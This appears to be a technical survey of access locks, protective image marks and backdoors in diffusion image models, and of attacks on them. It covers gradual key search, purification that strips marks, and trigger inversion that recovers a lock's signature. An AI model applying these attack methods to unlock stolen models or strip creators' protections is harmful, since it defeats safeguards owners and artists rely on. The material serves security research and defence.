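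| Noise | FID | Pictures with a detected face |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mask | 27.4 | 98.4% |
| Random wrong mask | 299.7 | 0.9% |
| Ordinary Gaussian noise | not computed | 0.0% |

Ordinary noise mostly produced images of nearly uniform colour, which were too similar for the researchers to compute an FID. A wrong mask produced blotches unrecognisable as faces. The model has no warning image, but these outputs still amount to refusal, and the face detector's results are more direct evidence of this than PCDiff's quality scores. The loss of image quality for key holders is less clear, because Tanaka and Nakamura report no FID for an unprotected model trained the same way.

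In further tests with 3,200 training photographs, setting σ to 2 weakened the lock, and the detector sometimes found faces in a large share of the pictures made with wrong masks. Setting σ to 5 reduced picture quality even for users with the key, so the researchers recommend values between 3 and 4. Block size had little effect on FID, so smaller blocks can lengthen the key with no obvious loss of quality, although the detector found somewhat more faces in wrong-mask pictures when the blocks were small.

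The method has so far been shown only on a model that generates faces without a prompt. Tanaka and Nakamura leave text-to-image models and latent models such as Stable Diffusion to future work. An owner also has to train the network on the secret noise, whereas PCDiff can add its new layers to a finished model with about a day of training on one graphics card.

### Does a partly correct mask partly work?

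Tanaka and Nakamura tested only random wrong masks, and list robustness to the "accidental use of similar weight masks" as future work.

A random mask agrees with the true one in about half of its blocks, and with 3,072 blocks the share will almost never fall outside 45 to 55%. The experiment therefore tests masks that are about half right. A mask that is 90 or 99% right would practically never come up by chance, but a thief could try to build one gradually.

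Quality may well improve gradually as the mask gets closer to the correct one. One wrong block gives the network noise of the wrong strength in a patch of four pixels in one colour channel, which seems more likely to cause a small blemish than to ruin the picture. The leaky results at σ = 2 also suggest that the network tolerates small mismatches.

If so, the thief can flip one block at a time and keep each change that helps, which would take thousands of comparisons rather than 2³⁰⁷². A single flip might make no visible difference early on, when every picture is a blur, but a thief who has the weights can use a more sensitive test. They can add noise to ordinary face photographs using a guessed mask and measure how well the network predicts that noise in each block. A correct guess should produce the kind of noise the network learned to predict, so the error should be lower relative to the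 noise strength. This attack is untested, but the published results don't rule it out.

### Long keys that gave way

Tanaka and Nakamura took inspiration from earlier locks on recognition models, which researchers did test with nearly correct keys. MaungMaung and Kiya (2021), in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key*, trained classifiers on images scrambled with a secret key. An authorised user scrambles each picture with the same key before submitting it.

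Three methods cut the picture into blocks of M by M pixels and treat every block identically. One shuffles the 3 × M × M colour values in a block into a secret order. Another inverts the values at secret positions, turning dark into light. The third replaces the values at secret positions with encrypted ones. With M = 4, each block has 48 values, which gives 48! possible orders (about 2²⁰³) for shuffling and 2⁴⁸ possible keys for each of the other methods.

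MaungMaung and Kiya imitated a thief by starting with a random key, swapping two of its elements, and keeping the swap if it made the classifier more accurate on a set of labelled pictures. The key has 1,128 possible pairs to swap. The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10, where an unprotected classifier scored 95.45%.

| Scrambling method (M = 4) | Right key | Random wrong keys, average | Key found by swapping |
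|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 92.58% | 20.23% | 25.66% |
| Inverting | 93.41% | 12.67% | 37.44% |
| Encrypting | 92.29% | 18.38% | 80.97% |

The search did poorly against shuffling and only somewhat better against inverting, but it largely defeated the encryption method. MaungMaung and Kiya explain that encrypted values contain almost no usable information, so the classifier relies on the positions that remain unencrypted. Each position that the thief gets right improves the accuracy and guides the next swap. About a thousand tests achieved most of what a search through 2⁴⁸ keys (about 280 trillion) would have. Combining all three methods gave the best protection in this test, where the estimated key reached only 11.00% accuracy, close to guessing.

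They also tested the right key with one element changed. With M = 4, this lowered performance by 9.7 percentage points for inverting, 5.2 for encrypting and 1.8 for shuffling. With M = 8, where the keys are four times as long, the drop was about 0.3 points or less for each of the three. Each error mattered less in the longer key, so more wrong keys are good enough to use.

In an extreme case, the longest keys gave almost no protection. With M = 16, inverting has 768 secret positions and 2⁷⁶⁸ possible keys, but the classifier scored 88.27% with random wrong keys, against 92.68% with the right one, because it had learned to recognise the pictures despite the inversions. The same setting worked on ImageNet, a larger collection with bigger pictures, where wrong keys gave only 0.97%. Very short keys fail because a thief can try them all. With M = 2, inverting has just 4,096 possible keys.

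Ito, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022), in *Access Control of Semantic Segmentation Models Using Encrypted Feature Maps*, moved the scrambling inside the network. Segmentation models label every pixel, so they need fine detail that scrambling the input blurs. Ito and colleagues instead shuffle the channels of a feature map, an intermediate result made up of many grids of numbers, called channels. A map with 256 channels has 256! possible orders, about 2¹⁶⁸⁴.

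The result depended more on which map they shuffled than on the huge number of possible keys. One network, DeepLabv3, scored 65.77 without protection, on a scale where 100 means the predicted regions overlap the true ones perfectly. Shuffling the last of six maps gave a score of 65.15 with the key and 3.49 without it. Shuffling the second map gave 51.38 with the key and 37.82 without it, so key holders lost much of the quality and outsiders still got much of it.

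*Staining and Locking Computer Vision Models Without Retraining* (Sutton, 2025) describes a later method that locks a trained vision model by changing its weights directly, without further training. A secret trigger in the input unlocks the model.

### Making every wrong key equally wrong

Cryptographers avoid the problem of nearly correct keys by ensuring that changing one bit alters everything that follows. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) bring this property to diffusion models in *Public Diffusion Models, Private Images*, but their scheme protects an image rather than the model. They assume that everyone has the model and can use it freely. The key controls who can recover a particular image from its encrypted latent.

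The scheme relies on inversion, which means running a diffusion model backwards to turn a picture into noise. The researchers use a sampler called O-BELM, whose steps can be undone exactly apart from rounding errors. At each step i they add secret noise δᵢ to the network's own noise prediction:

xᵢ₊₁ = a′ᵢxᵢ₋₁ + b′ᵢxᵢ + c′ᵢ(ε(xᵢ, i) + δᵢ)

Here ε(xᵢ, i) is the network's prediction and a′ᵢ, b′ᵢ and c′ᵢ are known constants. To decrypt, the user solves the same equation for xᵢ₋₁ and works back to the picture. The right key lets the user regenerate the δᵢ used at each step of encryption, so the secret noise cancels out. Otherwise, errors accumulate from step to step.

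The program computes the secret noise in two steps. It first feeds the key, the step number and a number specific to the request into a cryptographic hash function, which gives unrelated outputs even for similar inputs. It then uses the hash to seed a secure random number generator, which produces the noise. A key with one wrong bit therefore gives completely different noise, so a thief can't tell that the other bits were right.

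In tests with 20 steps, the right key recovered pictures with a PSNR of 25.4 decibels and an FID of 9.1. With one bit of the key flipped, the PSNR fell to 5.8 decibels and the FID rose to 576.9, about as bad as with no key. Zhang and colleagues include PCDiff and the noise mask in the same comparison, under a heading that describes a wrong key as one with a single flipped bit. But the PCDiff figures and the FIDs for the noise mask match the original papers' results for random wrong keys, so the comparison does not show how either lock responds to a nearly correct key.

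Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for security. In the attack they consider, the attacker submits pictures for encryption and then tries to tell which of two chosen pictures a new encrypted latent contains. Under their assumptions, the attacker's advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially with the number of steps in which errors grow. The crucial assumption is that errors grow exponentially. They tested this with the network's contribution to the error growth switched off, so they tested the sampler's constants and not the complete model.

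The attacker's estimated advantage also did not decline with more steps as expected, but rose from 3.4 × 10⁻¹¹ with 10 steps to 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 200. They calculate that an attack would take at least three million hours (about 342 years), or between 1.6 and 29 billion encryption requests. They acknowledge that a sufficiently powerful attacker might manage this, and suggest limiting the number of requests and changing keys. The overhead is stated in the introduction as under 5%, but a full cycle of encryption and decryption with 20 steps took 1.85 seconds with the key and 1.21 seconds without it.

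The protection covers only the final latent. Someone who obtains a half-decrypted latent, for instance from the computer's memory, has fewer steps left to undo, and those steps may not amplify the errors enough to hide the picture. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise running the whole decryption in a trusted environment, but a model's owner cannot rely on that once the model is stolen.

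## How can a mark inside a picture make a model refuse it?

Schemes that protect the person in a photograph or the artist behind a painting embed the signal in the picture as a protective mark.

Some marks block use of the picture for everyone, while others let people with a password or key restore it. *Generative Watermarking Against Unauthorized Subject-Driven Image Synthesis* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier approach that could only detect misuse. It added marks to pictures that a detector could later find in images generated from them. Detection was about 98% accurate when the researchers knew the attacker's model and prompts, and 74% when they knew neither.

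The schemes mostly guard against two uses. In editing, someone gives a model a picture and an instruction for changing it. In personalisation, someone uses a few pictures to teach a model a particular face, object or style, then generates new pictures with it. DreamBooth, a common personalisation method, fine-tunes the model to link a rare word such as "sks" to the subject.

### How cleaning removes a mark

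Many protective marks are adversarial perturbations, small pixel changes computed to mislead a neural network. PhotoGuard, for example, changes a picture so that an editing model's encoder, the network that compresses the picture into a latent, produces the wrong latent. Such marks don't require the model provider's cooperation. But they depend on a precise pattern, and an attacker can disturb that pattern, which researchers call purification, without visibly harming the picture.

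The simplest methods of removing the mark are JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and resizing, which blends neighbouring pixels. DiffPure uses a diffusion model to rebuild the picture, which removes much of the mark along with other noise. IMPRESS compares a picture with a model's reconstruction of it and uses the inconsistencies to find and remove the mark.

Zeng, Cao and Lin (2025), in *GuardDoor*, used the AI model GPT-4o to rate protection from 0 to 10. PhotoGuard scored 5.6 on untouched marked pictures, 4.5 after JPEG compression and 4.1 after IMPRESS. Li, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation*, found that cleaning also weakened four other kinds of perturbation, including MetaCloak, which its designers had built to withstand cleaning.

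Attackers also gain an advantage over time, because cleaning methods keep improving while an owner cannot strengthen the mark on a picture that others have already downloaded. *LightShed* (2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference, focuses on defeating perturbation-based protections.

### A backdoor that recognises the mark

GuardDoor, Zeng and colleagues' scheme, trains the editing model itself to recognise the mark. A photographer sends a picture to the model's provider and gets back a marked copy to publish. If someone asks the model to edit that copy, it returns a meaningless image, such as a black picture.

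The provider makes the mark by passing the picture once through an autoencoder, which compresses it into a latent and rebuilds it. The rebuilt picture looks almost the same but contains faint noise that depends on the picture's content. Zeng and colleagues wanted the mark to differ between pictures because an attacker could work out a fixed mark by submitting their own pictures for protection, then remove it from other people's. Marking took 0.03 seconds per picture, compared with 11.8 seconds for PhotoGuard, which runs a separate optimisation for each picture.

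The provider then fine-tunes the editing model's encoder f to minimise

L = ‖ g(f(x)) − x ‖ + α · ‖ f(h(x)) − f(b) ‖

Here x is an ordinary picture, g is the model's decoder, h(x) is the marked copy and b is a black picture. The first term keeps the model working on unmarked pictures. The second makes the encoder treat a marked picture as if it were black, so the rest of the model has nothing to edit. The weight α, set to 0.5 in the experiments, balances the two terms.

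Zeng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 in this way on 3,600 celebrity photographs and paintings, and tested it on 400 others. The table gives the PSNR, in decibels, between edits of the marked pictures and edits of the unmarked originals. A lower figure means stronger protection. EditShield is another perturbation method.

| Cleaning before the edit | PhotoGuard | EditShield | GuardDoor |
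|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 18.3 | 10.2 |
| Added noise | 19.6 | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| Enlarging and shrinking | 20.2 | 19.2 | 11.7 |
| DiffPure | 20.9 | 20.3 | 12.0 |
| JPEG compression | 20.7 | 20.6 | 13.5 |
| IMPRESS | 21.0 | 18.9 | 15.5 |

GuardDoor gave the strongest protection in every row, and GPT-4o still rated it 7.2 out of 10 after IMPRESS. But most of the cleaning was mild, with JPEG quality at 80 and DiffPure at a strength of 0.1. GuardDoor also did worse on HELEN, a collection of face photographs not used in training. Its PSNR on HELEN rose to 18.8 decibels after IMPRESS, about what PhotoGuard scored in the main test without cleaning.

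The marks in these experiments came from Stable Diffusion 2.1's own autoencoder, which creates two further risks. Anyone can download the autoencoder, so an attacker could mark thousands of pictures and train a network to remove the marks, which might work better than general-purpose cleaning. The model might also refuse innocent requests to edit its own output, because every picture it generates comes out of the same decoder and may contain similar noise. The tests used only photographs and paintings, so they don't show how often this would happen.

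### A message that breaks when someone cleans the picture

Anti-Tamper Perturbation, a scheme by Li and colleagues for online personalisation services, uses the fragility of marks to detect tampering. Each protected picture contains two hidden changes. A protective perturbation spoils what a model learns from the picture, and an authorising perturbation encodes a 32-bit message that the service checks before accepting the picture. Cleaning that weakens the protective perturbation also garbles the message, so the service rejects the request.

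The protective perturbation could garble the message too, since it also alters the picture. Li and colleagues keep the two apart with a block discrete cosine transform, which describes each block of 16 by 16 pixels as a sum of 256 wave patterns of different strengths. A random mask M assigns about half of these strengths to the message and the rest to the protection:

marked picture = F⁻¹[M ⊙ A(F(I)) + (1 − M) ⊙ P(F(I))]

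I is the original picture, F is the transform and F⁻¹ reverses it. A is a network that writes the message, and P adds the protective perturbation. Every pixel combines all the wave patterns in its block, so the message and the perturbation both spread across the whole picture. An attacker who does not know the mask can hardly remove one without disturbing the other.

The separation also required changing how protective perturbations are computed. The usual method limits the change to each pixel, which alters the strengths reserved for the message, and 8.2% of the message bits came out wrong. Applying the limits to the wave strengths instead cut the error rate to 0.05%.

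The service accepts a picture if at most three of the 32 bits are wrong. If an unmarked picture gave random bits, it would pass about once in 780,000 tries.

Li and colleagues tested the scheme with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DreamBooth on 50 people from each of two face collections, CelebA-HQ and VGGFace2. They report a protection success rate of 100% after JPEG compression, resizing or GridPure, a more advanced cleaning method. This figure counts every rejected request as a success, and one bad picture out of four is enough for a rejection, so it measures how reliably the service detects cleaning.

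If the attacker does not alter the pictures, the message stays intact and only the protective perturbation helps. When MetaCloak supplied that perturbation, a face detector found no face in 70% of the pictures generated from CelebA-HQ, compared with 49% for MetaCloak without the message.

The researchers also tested attackers who knew parts of the design and cleaned the wave strengths directly. When the attacker didn't know the mask, the attack left 50% of the message bits wrong. When the attacker knew the mask but used the wrong block size, 32% were wrong. An attacker who knew both got past the check, and the success rate fell to 33%. Li and colleagues consider a leak of both extremely unlikely and note that there are about 2⁷⁸⁶⁴¹⁴ possible masks. But if a service used one mask for all its pictures, a single leak would expose them all. An attacker might also try to copy a valid message from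 one picture to another.

A picture that never had a message would also be expected to show an error of 50%, so the service cannot tell a thoroughly cleaned picture from an unmarked one. It must either accept unmarked pictures, which lets the attacker in, or require every customer to have their pictures marked first.

A service could solve this by giving permitted pictures the message without the protective perturbation. The message would then signal permission, and refusal would be the default. One experiment suggests this is feasible, because the message alone did little harm. The face detector failed on 10.8% of pictures generated from inputs carrying only the message, against 9.8% for untouched inputs, although two measures of picture quality fell somewhat.

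### Passwords that restore permitted use

*Adapter Shield* (Jia, Miao and colleagues, 2025) lets the owner of a protected picture decide who may use it. The scheme addresses tools such as IP-Adapter and InstantID, which imitate a face or style from a single picture without fine-tuning. These tools use an image encoder to turn the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes its content, and feed the embedding to the diffusion model much like a text prompt.

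The scheme first encrypts the embedding. A trained network, the encryptor, combines the original embedding E with a password P to produce a very different one, and a second network, the decryptor, reverses this:

E′ = Enc(E, P)

E ≈ Dec(E′, P)

A program then changes the picture's pixels slightly until the image encoder's output comes close to E′. Someone who uses the picture without the password generates an image with a different face or style. A permitted user runs the encoder's output through the decryptor before passing it to the diffusion model.

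Jia and colleagues protected 200 faces and 50 paintings, each against two tools at once, and measured how similar the embeddings of the protected pictures were to those of the originals. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.07 to 0.14 for faces and 0.12 to 0.27 for paintings. With four older perturbation methods, designed to counter fine-tuning, it was between 0.72 and 0.96.

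JPEG compression undid part of the protection, even at a high quality setting of 90. In versions that targeted one tool at a time, compression raised the similarity from about 0 to 0.37–0.39 for faces and 0.67–0.69 for paintings. Light noise and blur weakened the protection less, probably because the program had simulated image distortions while it computed the marks.

Decryption with the right password brought the embedding back to a similarity of 0.92 to 0.99. These figures appear to come from decrypting the exact encrypted embedding, but a permitted user has only the protected picture. The program stops adjusting the pixels when the embedding's similarity to its encrypted target passes 0.75 for faces or 0.65 for paintings, so the decryptor would have to work from an imperfect copy. Compression could make that copy worse, and might lock out permitted users while helping attackers.

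The passwords are also easier to guess than their length suggests. A face password has 512 numbers, yet random passwords recovered the original embedding, to a similarity of at least 0.8, in 1.5% of attempts for faces and 5% for paintings. If each guess is independent, an attacker who has the decryptor would need on average about 67 tries for a face and 20 for a painting, though Jia and colleagues regard the risk as slight. The attacker would recognise a success because the protected picture still shows what the result should look like.

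The recovery rate was zero before the researchers added two training terms that push encrypted results apart. But without those terms, different passwords gave almost the same encrypted embedding for a face, so the password had little effect on the encryption.

*Who Controls the Authorization?* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets a key holder restore the original picture. It uses an invertible network, whose calculation can run in both directions. The network merges the owner's visible watermark into the picture, producing a copy to publish and a key. Running the network backwards with the key recovers the original almost without loss. If someone personalises a model on the published copy, traces of the watermark appear in the generated pictures and obscure details such as facial features.

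The supplement to *Who Controls the Authorization?* describes how permission would work. A company that offers the protection keeps the network on its own server. An applicant asks the picture's owner for permission, and the owner issues the key and a digital certificate. The company checks the certificate, lets the applicant restore the picture and logs the access. The applicant then has an unprotected copy, and logging the access does not control what happens to it.

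In personalisation tests, the protection raised the FID of generated pictures from 77 to 376 for 20 kinds of object and from 147 to 325 for ten painting styles. Against Textual Inversion, a personalisation method that learns a new "word" for the subject and leaves the model unchanged, the new scheme did about as well as an older perturbation method (FID 246 against 244), though the older one disguised people's identity slightly better. So the new scheme's main advantage there is that the owner can grant permission.

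Hu and colleagues describe their method as consistently robust to purification. In their supplement's examples, JPEG compression and artificial sharpening made little difference, but blurring significantly weakened the protection and left clearer faces in the generated pictures.

### Backdoors that need no mark in the picture

Marks cannot protect pictures that are already public. *RECOVER*, a newer detection method, tries to avoid this limitation, and *PersGuard* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) does so by putting all the protection in the model. The provider collects the pictures that need protection and plants a backdoor before releasing the model. If a user then personalises the model on those pictures, it stamps a warning sign on the output, leaves the subject out or replaces it, for instance turning a particular dog into a rabbit.

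The backdoor has to survive fine-tuning on protected pictures but disappear when the user trains on anything else. Liu and colleagues train the model on three goals together:

L = L_backdoor + 0.5 · L_normal + 0.1 · L_retention

The first term links a phrase such as "sks dog" to the replacement, and the second keeps ordinary prompts such as "dog" working. The third trains the model on the protected pictures in advance, the same way the user will later. When the user fine-tunes on those pictures, the error is already low, so training changes little and the backdoor stays. Unfamiliar pictures cause larger errors, and correcting them overwrites the backdoor.

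The tests used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DreamBooth's collection of 30 objects and animals. Liu and colleagues used CLIP to score the similarity between pictures, where 1 means a perfect match. Without protection, the generated pictures scored 0.96 for similarity to the user's training pictures. With the replacement backdoor, this fell to 0.78, while similarity to the replacement object rose from 0.76 to 0.93. Without the retention term, fine-tuning removed the backdoor. In another test, one model replaced all five celebrities with Superman.

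PersGuard has no mark to remove, so cleaning a picture is not an obvious way around it. But the basic version failed when the user chose a different rare word and a different training prompt. The similarity to the user's pictures was 0.94, almost as high as without protection. Training the backdoor on varied prompts lowered the similarity to 0.81, but varying only the rare word did not help.

Liu and colleagues also assumed that the provider has every picture the attacker will use, and left additional photographs to future work. The scheme has therefore been shown to protect only particular sets of pictures, and a new photograph of the same person might defeat it. Planting the backdoor took 300 steps, but the simulated users fine-tuned for only 50, so longer fine-tuning might remove it.

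*THEMIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) protects a different object, the small file that Textual Inversion produces. This file contains the new "word" for a subject and is about 30 kilobytes for Stable Diffusion 1.5. People share or sell these files online. The creator of a file for the Eiffel Tower may want to allow paintings of the tower but not fake photographs of it on fire.

The creator therefore trains the new word by pairing ordinary prompts with pictures of the tower, and pairing prompts that add a forbidden expression, such as "on fire", with an unrelated picture, such as a red teapot. The backdoor is in the file, so it also works when the user runs an unmodified public model.

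Wu and colleagues tested four kinds of forbidden content on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and an earlier latent diffusion model. They asked 100 people whether the generated pictures matched the forbidden prompts. With protected files, 95 to 100% of the pictures did not match, compared with 2 to 47% with ordinary files. Misspelling the forbidden words lowered the share for protected files only to 89 to 95%, and fine-tuning the file on its own harmless output had little effect. Some attacks produced the forbidden content, but the pictures no longer showed the right subject.

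Long lists of forbidden words reduce the quality of permitted pictures, because the new word consists of only about a thousand numbers. An attacker may also be able to get around the restriction more easily by generating harmless pictures of the tower, then using them to train another word without the backdoor or adding flames with an editing model. Wu and colleagues assume that attackers cannot train their own word, but attackers can use the protected file to generate the pictures they would need.

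### Models whose providers do not take part

GuardDoor and PersGuard offer no protection against a model whose provider has not planted the backdoor. For an unmodified editing model, GuardDoor's mark is only faint noise of a kind that the model's own autoencoder produces. PersGuard leaves the pictures unchanged, so any other model can learn from them normally. Both experiments started from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and an attacker could use an original copy of it. With GuardDoor, an attacker could instead restore the original encoder, since the provider changes nothing else.

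Anti-Tamper Perturbation's check no longer applies when the attacker runs the model privately. The protective perturbation remains and has some effect on other models. When Li and colleagues switched to Stable Diffusion 1.5, the face detector failed on 30% of the generated pictures, compared with 1% for unprotected inputs. But the attacker can clean the pictures without anyone noticing. Li and colleagues argue that generating pictures privately takes much more computing power than sending requests to a service. That is a modest obstacle for personalisation, since their DreamBooth runs took under six minutes on a server with professional graphics cards.

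Adapter Shield and the invertible network need no cooperation from the provider of the attacker's model, because the protection is in the altered pixels. However, it depends on how the attacker's model encodes pictures. When Jia and colleagues prepared marks for one image encoder and tested them on another, the similarity to the original rose from 0.02 to 0.29 for faces and from 0.13 to 0.51 for paintings. Preparing marks for both encoders closed most of this gap but raised the time per painting from about four minutes to eight. It also cannot cover an encoder released after the picture is online.

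## Can a thief who has the model work out a fixed signal?

A thief who has the model can often work out a fixed signal with trigger inversion, a method that defenders developed to check downloaded models for backdoors. Defenders freeze the model's weights, treat the unknown trigger as a variable, and adjust it until the hidden behaviour appears. Neural Cleanse, an early version for classifiers, searches for a small pattern for each label that makes the model assign that label to every picture. If one label needs a far smaller pattern than the others, the model probably has a backdoor.

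A thief can run the same kind of search on a locked model. The task is easier than the defender's because the thief, unlike the defender, knows that the hidden behaviour is producing good pictures. The thief can blur or shrink ordinary photographs to make inputs, with the originals as the correct outputs, and then look for a pattern that lowers the model's error when added to every input.

### An example with one pixel

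Suppose a picture has a single pixel of brightness x, the correct output is x itself, and the locked model subtracts 0.2 from whatever it receives. A key holder adds 0.2 to the input and gets the right answer. The thief doesn't know this number, so they add a guess N. The output is x + N − 0.2, and the squared error is

(x + N − 0.2 − x)² = (N − 0.2)²

The slope of this error is 2(N − 0.2). At N = 0 the slope is −0.4, so raising N lowers the error. If the thief repeatedly subtracts a quarter of the slope from N, N goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, halving the remaining distance to 0.2 with every step. The brightness x no longer appears in the formula, so every input leads to the same answer.

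A real signature has many values, but backpropagation, the calculation used to train neural networks, gives the slope for all of them at once, so the thief doesn't have to try possible signatures one by one.

The example leaves out the warning image. If a locked model returned exactly the same warning for every wrong guess, the error would have zero slope. Trained networks usually respond more gradually, but only an experiment can show whether the slope is steep enough for a thief to follow.

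### What the theorem in *GoodDiffusion* proves

Qin and colleagues support the attack with a theorem. The thief adds a surrogate signature N, covering the whole picture, to the inputs of a model locked with a static signature k. According to the theorem, optimising N makes the model's score function match the one for the true signature, and N then approximates k. For any noisy picture, the score function gives the direction in which the picture becomes more probable. Diffusion networks learn this function, or something equivalent, when they learn to remove noise.

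The proof assumes that the input pictures x₁ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and that a fixed, invertible matrix A turns each input into its target, so x₀ = Ax₁. In the bridge formula, the picture at step t is then also Gaussian. Its mean is Mμ and its covariance is C, where

M = pₜI + qₜA

C = MΣMᵀ + rₜ²I

and I is the identity matrix. The score of such a distribution at a point x is

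s(x) = −C⁻¹(x − Mμ)

Qin and colleagues then take the mean to be M(μ + k) for signed inputs and M(μ + N) for the thief's inputs. They assume that the network has learned the score perfectly and that the optimiser has made the two scores equal. Because C is invertible, this gives

x̃ₜ − M(μ + k) = x̂ₜ − M(μ + N)

where x̃ₜ is the intermediate picture with the true signature and x̂ₜ is the one with the surrogate. They write both out with the bridge formula, using separate random noises ε and ε′, and most terms cancel:

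qₜA(k − N) = rₜ(ε − ε′)

The noise averages to zero, so the left side must be zero. Since A is invertible, N equals k.

This argument wrongly includes the term qₜAk in the mean M(μ + k), as if signing an input also changed its target. But the lock pairs signed inputs with the unaltered originals, and the proof itself keeps x₀ unchanged in the intermediate pictures. Signing should therefore move the mean only by pₜk. With that correction, k and N both cancel, so the equation places no constraint on N.

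The conclusion can be rescued by comparing the two score functions at the same point x. Their difference is

pₜC⁻¹(k − N)

which is zero only if N equals k, provided that pₜ is not zero. The average squared difference forms a bowl with its lowest point at k, as in the one-pixel example, so gradient descent would reach it.

This version does not need A to be invertible, and in two of the three tasks it is not. Shrinking a picture from 256 by 256 to 64 by 64 pixels merges every 16 pixels into one, and masking deletes pixels, so no matrix can recover the original from the input. Gaussian blur is invertible in principle, but undoing it greatly amplifies any noise.

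Real photographs are not Gaussian either, but the match would still be unique, because adding a signature to every input shifts the whole distribution of intermediate pictures, and different shifts always produce different distributions. The Gaussian assumption matters for the smooth bowl, which guarantees that the thief can find the match by gradient descent.

The remaining assumptions are harder to defend. Both versions of the proof ignore the warning image and assume the network was trained only on signed inputs. A real locked network has been trained on signed and plain inputs, but not on pictures with a half-correct signature, which the search has to pass through. Assuming a perfect score on the training distribution doesn't determine what the network does on those pictures. The theorem also gives no limit on the number of steps or pairs the thief needs, so the claim that recovery is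 efficient depends on the experiment.

### Recovering the static signature

Qin and colleagues attacked the static version of their lock on the I2SB bridge model, using CelebA faces. The simulated thief had 10,000 pairs from the training set and knew that the signature is added to the input. The surrogate started as random noise over the whole picture, so the thief did not need to know that the real signature was a patch in one corner.

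The optimisation ran for 100 iterations, each on 256 pairs. The program added the surrogate to each source picture, mixed in the target and some noise as in normal training, and compared the network's prediction with the correct one. This takes one pass through the network per pair, whereas generating a finished picture takes many.

The recovered pattern closely resembled the real patch. The table compares the pictures that it unlocked with those that a key holder would get.

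| Task | Abuse rate with surrogate | FID, true signature | FID, surrogate | PSNR, true signature | PSNR, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging | 98.52% | 25.61 | 56.97 | 30.92 | 29.65 |
| Inpainting | 69.16% | 23.47 | 86.16 | 21.69 | 19.54 |
| Deblurring | 99.97% | 24.75 | 65.95 | 30.68 | 25.50 |

Without any signature, the abuse rate had been zero in all three tasks, so the attack defeated the lock. The thief's pictures were still worse than a key holder's. Their squared error was about a third higher for enlarging and more than three times as high for deblurring, and their FID was at least twice as high in every task.

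The lower rate for inpainting may be weak evidence of the lock's strength. Even with the true signature, inpainted pictures averaged only 21.69 decibels, which is within the estimated range for the abuse threshold (18.3 to 23.6). Some of the thief's pictures that failed the test might therefore have failed for a key holder too. Qin and colleagues do not report how many authorised pictures pass.

The amount of computation the attack needs is also uncertain. The attack's optimiser, AdamW, normally changes each value by no more than about the learning rate, 0.01, at each step, so a value could move by about 1 in 100 steps. The correct value is zero everywhere outside the patch, but roughly a third of the surrogate's starting values were more than 1 away from zero, so 100 steps seem too few for a close match. The 100 "iterations" may instead be passes through all 10,000 pairs, which would make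 about 3,900 steps.

The original model trained for 3,000 steps with batches of the same size, so the attack took either about 3% as many steps as the original training or more steps than it. In the second case, the thief would save little by stealing the model, at least for one this small. A thief with the same pairs could also fine-tune the model to remove the lock.

### What inversion methods for diffusion models assume

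Defenders had already adapted trigger inversion to diffusion models, which have no labels to search through. Their methods rely instead on assumptions about how a trigger behaves, and these assumptions determine which locks the methods could help a thief open.

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, assume that the trigger shifts the average of the starting noise and that the network's output shifts in proportion. They look for a pattern τ that minimises

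‖ average of M(ε + τ, T) − λτ ‖

Here M is the network's noise prediction, T is the first denoising step, ε is random noise, and λ is a constant, set to 0.5 for a common type of diffusion model. The search for the trigger needs no pictures. The method then generates images with the recovered trigger and checks for outputs that are nearly identical and not noisy. Average detection accuracy was close to 100% on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models.

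The value of λ depends on the attack, but *TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoids having to guess it. It also assumes a fixed pattern added to the starting noise. With the right trigger, the gap between the network's output and the ordinary training target does not depend on the random noise. *TERD* therefore feeds in two different noises with the same candidate trigger and minimises the difference between the two gaps, with an extra term to keep the candidate from shrinking to zero. It then refines the result by generating pictures with it.

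The search took 11 to 24 minutes on one graphics card, less than 1% of the time needed to train the model. For the eyeglasses attack by Chou and colleagues, the distance between the recovered trigger and the real one was 20.7, compared with 32.9 for Elijah. A distance of 20.7 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.37 in each of the 3,072 values of a small colour picture. The recovered triggers were therefore far from exact, but Mo and colleagues could still use them to classify every tested model correctly as clean or backdoored.

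*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) searches for an added pattern that makes the outputs alike. This search would fail on a lock, because requests without the signature already produce identical warning images and adding the signature restores the variety. A thief could instead search for a pattern that makes the outputs differ. This might not require pairs of inputs and correct outputs, but Jiang and colleagues tested only ordinary backdoors.

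Truong and Le (2025) report in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* that Elijah and TERD work poorly when the trigger has a complex shape or appeared in few training examples. Their method, PureDiffusion, recovers the trigger by following its effect through many denoising steps and assuming that triggered outputs resemble one another. In some tests the recovered trigger activated the backdoor more reliably than the original, and Truong and Le suggest that attackers could use it to strengthen their backdoors. A surrogate signature could therefore in principle work better than the real one, though it did not in Qin and colleagues' experiment.

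None of these methods applies directly to *GoodDiffusion*, because they assume the trigger is in the random starting noise, whereas a bridge model starts from a picture. Elijah's search for a shifted average would probably also miss Tanaka and Nakamura's noise mask, which changes the strength of the noise but leaves its average at zero.

### How practical is inversion?

Trigger inversion doesn't always work, but it gave acceptable results in more than half of the test rounds in TrojAI, a US research programme on hidden backdoors, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). According to the same report, the search can take a lot of computation and careful tuning, and it works poorly when several triggers lead to the same label.

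*TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026), which presents a new backdoor attack, reports that Elijah often recovered the trigger but had to search one class of pictures at a time and generate 512 images for each candidate. Someone then had to inspect the images for suspicious content. A thief attacking a restoration lock avoids most of this work, because a program can compare each result with the known original.

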